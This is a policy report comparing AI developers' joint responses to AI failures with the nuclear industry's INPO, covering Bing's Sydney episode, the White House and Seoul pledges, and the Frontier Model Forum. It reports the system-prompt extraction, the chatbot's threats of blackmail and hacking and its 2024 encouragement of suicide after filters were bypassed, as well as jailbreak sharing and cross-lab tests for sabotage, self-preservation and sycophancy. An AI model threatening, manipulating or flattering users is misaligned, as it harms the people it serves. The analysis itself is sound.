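# How AI companies responded together, or did not, to AI failures from 2023 to 2026

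## What a founding disaster is, and what would count as a joint response

Between 2023 and 2026, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems had a series of public failures. The chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine adopted a persona called Sydney that unnerved users. Google's Gemini produced images of people that caused an outcry, and xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages. Several teenagers who had confided in chatbots took their own lives. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, broke into the computer systems of outside organisations.

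A company whose product fails in public usually changes that product, but its rivals may change nothing, or each may respond separately. This report is about whether competing AI developers bound themselves to anything together after a public AI failure, as American nuclear utilities did after an accident in 1979. Writers on AI policy often use those utilities as a comparison.

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language using a language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text. Before any user types, the company gives the chatbot standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might set its name, its tone and the subjects it should refuse. The company can rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model, so this is often the quickest fix after an embarrassing failure, but it doesn't fix other companies' chatbots. A frontier developer is a company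 that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Thousands of other firms build products on those models.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted in Unit Two of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission to find out why. It addressed its first recommendation to the industry, which it said "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that they fund and whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

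*Changing Business as Usual* gives the fullest short description of how INPO works. It is a chapter of the report by the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the commission was looking for a model that oil companies could copy. At that time INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were borrowed for that one inspection from utilities other than the one under review. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them on site.

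Each site then got a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, which one former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met alone with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

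Utilities face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with good grades and expects its policyholders to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight, and none had tried. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close.

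The other standard example is the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Chemical producers' associations, first in Canada and later in the United States, then made their members sign up to Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes. By 2010 the programme operated in 53 countries.

### Does it take a disaster?

Cases like these are the basis for the claim that effective self-regulation tends to follow a shared disaster. A founding disaster is an accident after which the firms in an industry create a lasting body to police one another. The usual explanation is that firms learn from the accident that the public will punish all of them for what the worst of them does. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard book on INPO, takes its title from the utilities' discovery that they were in this position.

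Some of the best evidence for the claim is a detail about insurance law. As Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out, Congress had already made every reactor operator share the cost of a major accident at anyone else's plant, in a 1975 amendment. So the utilities had a direct financial reason to watch each other four years before Three Mile Island, and they built nothing. Trout adds a complication, though: the earlier scheme collected money only after an accident, and the utilities' mutual insurer, which came later, charged premiums in advance. The accident and the upfront bill arrived close together, and the history does not separate their effects. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has some interest in the insurance half of the story.)

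Government regulation shows a similar pattern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of American drug approval, which became mandatory only after a 1937 medicine killed more than 100 people. This is weaker support than it looks, because a legislature reacting to deaths is different from competitors agreeing to inspect each other. In a partial counterexample from the same survey, airline industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some certification, because they thought aviation would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Much stricter rules came only after crashes, notably the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

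The 1984 Bhopal disaster helped make Responsible Care compulsory for Canadian chemical producers, but the policy already existed. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, found that the producers wrote a nonbinding one-page statement of policy in 1979, in response to earlier accidents and falling public trust. A dozen companies signed it in 1983, but several others balked because their lawyers feared that a court might hold them to it. Bhopal, together with a bad opinion poll, then led the producers' association to make signing a condition of membership.

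A joint response to a disaster may not work. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the American version of Responsible Care, in which companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the trade association. No outsider had to verify the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The Canadian programme was stricter. It added external verification in 1994, and its association once asked a member to leave for neglecting its duties to the public.

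Other industries have had disasters without creating a body like INPO. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, oil companies promised to fund research into cleaning up spills, but according to the oil spill commission, they forgot the promise as memories faded. The commission said the oil industry could now copy INPO if it made changes, because nuclear plants were few, fixed and alike, whereas drilling companies varied enormously and worried about trade secrets and antitrust suits.

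A regulator may matter more than the shock of a disaster. Trout cites work arguing that a constant threat of tighter regulation keeps companies in the nuclear arrangement honest. The oil spill commission describes an opposite case. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the big investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, with the banks failing, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

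The disagreement about AI is partly over whether the industry has to wait for a disaster before it acts together. Trout sees no reason the industry could not act before its own Three Mile Island, though he thinks the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. Simpson, Ortega and Trager also draw on aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and are fairly hopeful about voluntary bodies. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, is less hopeful. It says that voluntary schemes can lay the groundwork for formal rules, but that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough.

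The sample is small and biased toward famous cases. An industry that quietly policed itself without a catastrophe would probably not get a book like Rees's, and much of what later writers say about INPO comes from that one book.

### Five tests

If two companies add the same warning to their chatbots in the same week, they may have agreed on it, or copied each other, or taken the same legal advice. A joint response in the full sense has to pass five tests:

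1. Two or more competing developers adopted the same written standard.
2. The episode prompted it, as dates and stated reasons show.
3. Someone other than the firm checks compliance.
4. A breach has a consequence.
5. It still operates a year later.

The test about dates and reasons is needed because companies are often already preparing a pledge when something goes wrong, and the incident then gets credit for it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI systems after their release, explains why outside checking matters. When developers regulate themselves, enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Some of the most useful safeguards are attestations, in which a company certifies a fact about its own system, and these mean little unless a trusted third party backs them.

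The tests are deliberately strict. A response can fail several of them and still do good, and one company fixing its own product may protect more people than a joint statement does.

### INPO against the tests

INPO passes all five, but it took years to do so.

There is clear evidence of a common written standard from later years. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes shared performance objectives and criteria that were broader than the federal rules and aimed above the legal minimum. But in March 1980, a year after the accident, INPO was still working out those benchmarks, and its president, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, called the first plant visits "pilot" evaluations. The utilities also may not count as "competing". American utilities at the time mostly sold electricity in their own territories,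 so they gave away less by opening their plants to each other than AI developers would.

Three Mile Island prompted INPO, but accounts differ on whose idea it was. Short accounts, such as Claims Journal (2010), say the industry acted on the recommendation of President Carter's panel. William Lee, INPO's chairman, dated the idea earlier. In the transcript of a public briefing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), Lee said that many in the industry, having mistaken regulatory compliance for safety, saw in April and May 1979 that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. Lee was speaking to the industry's regulator and had a strong reason to present INPO as the utilities' own initiative. In either account, the dates and the stated reason suggest that INPO was a response to the accident.

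INPO's inspectors come from outside the utility they inspect, which is enough to meet the test on checking, but they still come from within the industry. The industry also pays for them, a conflict of interest that the Union of Concerned Scientists has raised. INPO keeps its reports confidential. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had skipped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. GAO recommended that the NRC stop doing that.

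The clearest proof that breaching INPO's standards had consequences came in 1988, nine years after its founding, so an assessment made in 1981 would have had to mark the question "unknown". INPO has no legal authority, and some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides on its history published by the Washington think tank CSIS. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and held more meetings. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

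INPO has lasted far longer than a year. In March 1980 it had 36 people in temporary offices, 11 of them on loan, and a budget of $11 million. Thirty years later it had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member. But only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although Oklo, a start-up that OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed, says it hopes to. Membership is voluntary, and most of the would-be builders have never built a reactor. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers, who have not seen the gains in efficiency and reliability that older members have, are more likely to regard INPO as red tape.

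## Bing's "Sydney" persona, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, with a waiting list for everyone else. Microsoft (2023) said it needed feedback from real use to improve its models and planned to expand to millions of people within weeks. The main new feature, a chatbot beside the search box, ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose own chatbot, ChatGPT, had come out ten weeks earlier.

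Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got the chatbot to reveal what looked like its system prompt, including the codename Sydney and a rule against disclosing it. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, the chatbot listed his public details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and the message then disappeared from the screen.

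The most famous exchange took place on the evening of 14 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, described it in a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). In a two-hour conversation, Roose steered the chatbot away from search and asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. He said he was happily married, and it contradicted him. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice and links, then went back to declaring its love.

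### What caused it

The name Sydney came from the system prompt, which addressed the model as Sydney while telling it to call itself Bing. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked prompt was genuine. The model's threats and declarations of love are harder to explain.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February post about the first week of testing, Microsoft gave two causes for the behavior. Chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft expected most users never to see the problem because it took "a lot of prompting" to produce.

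Roose's chat fits this account fairly well. He admitted he had pushed the chatbot to test its limits, and he suspected his questions about dark fantasies had led to the answers. He also wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know why the chatbot had said it loved him, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

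Von Hagen's case fits less well, because he seems to have asked a short, fairly neutral question. The chatbot could search the web, where his screenshot was public. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes a version of the reply with "security and privacy" in place of "integrity and confidentiality", so he may have got this kind of answer more than once.

Scott also told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney on the public in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after being compared with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen, and added: "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the exchange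 was real, and Microsoft declined to comment (*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, 2023). Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who spotted the post, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on.

Scott may have been right that the problem could not have been found in a lab. But if the complaint posted on Microsoft's website was real, public testing had revealed the problem more than two months before the launch.

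### The turn limits

On 17 February, three days after Roose's conversation, Microsoft capped the chatbot at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and its reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It also changed the system prompt, and the chatbot now responded to questions about its feelings or about Sydney by saying it would "prefer not to continue this conversation".

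The cap would have ended Roose's chat long before the declaration of love. It might not have stopped the reply to von Hagen.

Many users were angry and asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats, and it began raising the limits within days. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Digital Trends (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported several of the increases as they happened.

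| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Six weeks after the first cap, the session limit was four times as high and had passed 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president who announced several of the increases, said that steady engineering progress had given the company the confidence to make them. Outsiders had no way to check whether this was true.

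Microsoft later raised the session limit again, to 30. In October 2023 it still listed limits on session length among its safeguards, as a way to control "conversational drift", so a much looser version of the fix lasted at least eight months. It is unclear whether a limit still applied in February 2024, when users found prompts that made the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threaten them and encourage suicide. Many of them thought Sydney had come back. Microsoft said that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody using the service as intended would see such replies.

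### The Deployment Safety Board

When Bing's chatbot launched, Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which they had set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft's October 2023 statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a further product. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and third-party evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product it had built on the model.

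Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. It also said it had tested the Bing chatbot extensively before the February preview, partly with OpenAI, and that some testers had used it as ordinary customers would. If that account is accurate, the launch went wrong despite a good deal of checking.

In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), Campbell told the court that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. Musk's lawyers had called her to support their claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Her testimony doesn't contradict Microsoft's statement, because the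 board could have reviewed GPT-4 after this public test had begun. Earlier press accounts had also said that OpenAI's own board of directors did not know about the test, and that this contributed to the directors' decision to remove Altman in November 2023.

If Gupta was talking to GPT-4 in November 2022, the clearest early warning came from a test the joint board had not yet approved. But Microsoft's spokesperson tied the Sydney codename to "earlier models", and the dates alone don't show which model Gupta was using.

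Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the main launch about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model. Neither the warning nor the Deployment Safety Board stopped the launch, and it is not known whether the warning went through the board.

### Google and the pause letter

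In early February, before the Sydney stories appeared, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in response to ChatGPT and Microsoft's plans. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, accused Microsoft of pushing Google to give up its earlier caution. Google opened Bard to its first public users on 21 March 2023 and, like Microsoft, capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. It may have copied Microsoft or reached the idea independently. The two companies had no agreement, and each could change its cap at any time, as Microsoft was then doing almost weekly.

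The day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter signed by AI researchers and industry figures. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. The letter does not mention Bing or Sydney. It criticizes a race to build systems that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control. That description applies equally to Sydney and to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier.

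In July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation with Sydney in Senate testimony calling for stronger regulation. Leading developers made their voluntary commitments at the White House the same month.

Public opinion is a poor guide to how much Sydney mattered. Tong reported for Reuters that in a May 2023 poll more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's possible negative effects, and 61 percent believed it could threaten civilisation. Distrust that broad would give every developer a reason to act. But by May the public had also heard about GPT-4 and the pause letter, so the poll can't isolate how much Sydney damaged the reputation of other chatbots.

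### The five tests

The turn limits were one company's fix, so they fail the first test. They pass the second because Microsoft's notices tie them to the long conversations that had caused the trouble. Nobody outside Microsoft checked the limits, and the company faced no penalty for loosening them. For the fifth test, the record ends after eight months.

The Deployment Safety Board comes closer to a joint standard, because it applied agreed triggers for review to two developers. ChatGPT and Bing competed for the same users, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest backer and its customer. The board predates Sydney by more than a year, so the episode cannot have prompted it. Each company's staff could question the other's work, which provided some check, but a weak one because both companies wanted the same product to succeed. If Campbell's testimony is accurate, a test went ahead without review,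 and the board is not known to have penalized Microsoft. The board does meet the last criterion, since it was still operating in October 2023.

### Useful publicity or an ignored warning

There is a strong case that Sydney was harmless. No injuries are known, and Roose himself pointed out that the chatbot could only talk about hacking computers, not do it. In Microsoft's first week of testing, 71 percent of users gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs up.

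Sydney certainly attracted publicity: Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, reported that his post collecting some of the strangest replies had drawn more than a million visitors. The evidence that this attention helped Microsoft is weaker. About a month after the launch, Microsoft announced in *The New Bing and Edge* that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, but it credited years of steady growth, with only "a little bit of a boost" from the million or more people using the preview. Some of those preview users would have come without Sydney.

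Microsoft concluded that public testing worked. Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, later cited the remark as an example of the wrong approach. In May 2023, Microsoft called the preview critical to its success.

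Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" in an interview with TIME. He was concerned that nobody had designed the behaviour, though he did not think Bing was about to hurt anyone. Developers trained chatbots to be polite by rewarding good answers, and in his view this made a system they did not understand look friendly. He expected more capable systems, built in the same way and connected to the internet, to fail just as unpredictably and do more damage. Roose's more immediate worry was that chatbots would learn to influence their users and sometimes persuade them to do destructive things.

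Leahy's argument is a forecast, and the events of February 2023 could not confirm it. The charge that Microsoft ignored a warning is better supported, because of the complaint from India. But that complaint is one unverified forum post, and it is stronger evidence of a failure to pass information along than of a decision to take a known risk.

The lack of victims also helps to explain why Google and Microsoft reached no agreement. The American utilities created INPO under pressure from a presidential commission after an accident ruined a reactor. Google faced no similar pressure and was preparing to launch its own chatbot.

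## The joint pledges and bodies of 2023 to 2025

Five months after the Sydney episode, Microsoft and Google signed the same list of safety promises. This was the first of several agreements that competing AI developers reached between 2023 and 2025, some of them pledges to governments and others arrangements between the companies. The signatories rarely gave a past failure as their reason. They were mostly worried about what more powerful systems might do later, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

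### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outside experts (a practice called red-teaming);
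2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-made sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
7. support research on social risks such as bias, and work to protect privacy and children;
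8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the July promises referred to particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. The text listed GPT-4 as one of the existing models, so the promises on red-teaming and public reports did not apply to the model behind Sydney. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

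The request came from the government. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Biden and Vice President Harris had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and the companies then asked for a second meeting about cybersecurity. The fact sheet mentions no accident or chatbot, but it does refer to AI's "track record" of bias and discrimination, so past harm was part of the reason for the commitments on that subject. Sydney may have added to the general unease, but the documents don't show it.

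The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep them until such rules were in place. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, were unsure whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation. They also noted that the companies had promised to test their models but had not said how a bad result would affect the decision whether to release a model.

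### Did the companies keep their promises?

The government set up no system for checking whether companies kept the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

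The average score was about 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. This doesn't show that membership improved their behaviour, because the commitments suited companies that build the largest models, and some of the lower scorers built few models or none.

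Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros, three scores of two-thirds and no full marks, the average can't exceed 21 percent.) Anthropic was the only company that showed it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

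These scores measure what companies disclosed, not how they behaved. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, perhaps because the details would help a thief. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three weight-security indicators, so some disclosure was possible.

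Other scores were probably too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed on watermarking, which helped push its average to 92 percent. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, but a company that sells a model has good reason to describe what it can do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

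The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. A company that red-teamed its models in 2024 might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories to future pledges should report after six months on what they had done about each promise, and say which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments also secured the next big pledge, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 at a summit they hosted together. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at the summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others joined later, bringing the total to 20. The signatories included xAI and every member of the Frontier Model Forum.

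Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that sets out how it will assess severe risks from its most advanced models. The company must define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. If it can't bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is much more specific than the White House text, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Two signatories could find the same danger in similar models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its pledge.

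According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The governments got other companies to accept the same practice, and no particular failure prompted it.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories still had not, including all three Chinese signatories it named. The pledge probably had some effect on the rest. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks. More than half of those announcements came in 2025, around or after the deadline.

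The frameworks are weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria, many borrowed from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave low scores. Their most serious complaint was that the promises are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Lawmakers have begun to write the frameworks into reporting requirements, so this vagueness could carry over into companies' legal duties.

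### The Frontier Model Forum

In the second White House commitment, companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. The joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, credits the work of governments and international bodies and mentions no failure by any company. The timing suggests that the four companies had been preparing the Forum while they negotiated the commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As of June 2026 those six were still the only members, and xAI was not among them.

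A company can join the Forum if it shows that it has the resources to develop or deploy frontier models, a track record on safety and a clear intention to contribute. Members fund the Forum, and their representatives make up its board. Its income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure is little more than a quarter of INPO's early budget, without adjusting for inflation.

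Most of the Forum's published work is guidance, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus among members about when a model's biological abilities call for extra safeguards. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founders and several philanthropists paid for. In 2025 the fund gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. An earlier grant helped produce a 322-question test of how well AI models can solve practical problems in virus research.

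The Forum is useful to its members, but it doesn't do INPO's central job, inspection. It has published no assessment of any member.

### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum's most concrete achievement is a contract. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. Staff and company lawyers had spent about a year working out what the members could exchange and what legal protection they would need. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

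- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who the attackers may be and how they work.
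- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or a model's capacity to act on its own.

Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged all three kinds. The shared material included collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

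The update doesn't say how often members shared, or whether any of them warned the others before an attack succeeded. It describes the agreement as voluntary and says it "enables" members to share, so a member that shares nothing probably isn't violating it.

### What the agreement leaves out

A company's AI failure can embarrass the whole industry without falling under any of the three categories. If Sydney had declared its love to Roose in 2025, the incident would not have counted as an attack, a breach or a dangerous capability. Someone might call it a flaw in "intended functionality", but the Forum described the agreement as "narrowly scoped" and aimed at national security and public safety. That description does not cover offensive speech, bias or emotional harm to a teenager.

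The Forum's other work has similar limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. None of the titles refers to offensive speech, bias or children. Several developers signed child-safety principles outside the Forum in April 2024.

This focus is narrower than the one the founders announced in 2023, when they spoke of "a wide range of potential risks" and of sharing knowledge about trust and safety, the industry's name for work on harmful content and abuse. It is unclear when or why it narrowed. The White House commitments also covered bias and children, but only in general terms.

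The Frontier Model Forum defends the agreement's "deliberately narrow" scope in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argues that companies share more when they know exactly how other firms will use the information, so the agreement limits use to nine purposes, all related to safety or security. In its view, clear categories also put the right specialists in touch with each other and spare them a flood of irrelevant reports. It adds that companies will stop sharing if they fear that it will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage to a rival.

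The last point has a basis in antitrust law, because competitors who discuss their products in private may be accused of collusion. The oil spill commission had raised the same worry about drilling companies. Testifying to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's executive director asked for clearer guidance on what companies could legally share (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

The argument works well for jailbreaks and weapons. It does less to explain why the companies created no second channel, with its own rules, for harm that chatbots do to ordinary users. A company that noticed its model encouraging self-harm could have warned its rivals without revealing much about its products.

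### Reporting incidents

The May brief also distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and usually happens before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting happens afterwards, when a company notifies a government body, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage, which the company mostly does itself.

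The Forum recommended that governments define a reportable incident precisely, consult the companies that would have to report, and allow enough time for proper analysis. It argued that near misses and minor incidents mostly belong in voluntary channels. This makes sense because a flood of trivial reports could hide the serious ones. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and the recommendation would leave most early warnings in a channel that the public can't see. INPO's private warnings to utilities raised the same problem.

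The brief sets no common reporting rule for members, but it warns that today's arrangements will be hard to revise "if and when a major incident forces reactive decision-making under pressure". In other words, the Forum wanted to settle the rules before a disaster shaped them.

### Rivals copying models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, apparently a new use for the Forum. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The industry calls this adversarial when the developer does it at scale and against the stronger model's terms of service.

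Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the Frontier Model Forum's public documents support its report only indirectly. The February update and the May brief describe what members share but don't mention distillation. *Adversarial Distillation*, a separate February brief from the Forum, treats distillation as a security risk because a copy may keep the original model's abilities and lose its safeguards. Meserole made the same case to Congress in June.

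That risk is real, and distillation also poses a commercial one, because it lets a competitor obtain cheaply what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent a great deal to build. If Bloomberg is right, the three companies had a strong business reason to cooperate as well as a safety reason, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's publicly available models. Their researchers placed the models in simulated situations and looked for sabotage, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when they are wrong or in danger. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most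 robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, such as requests for detailed instructions on making drugs.
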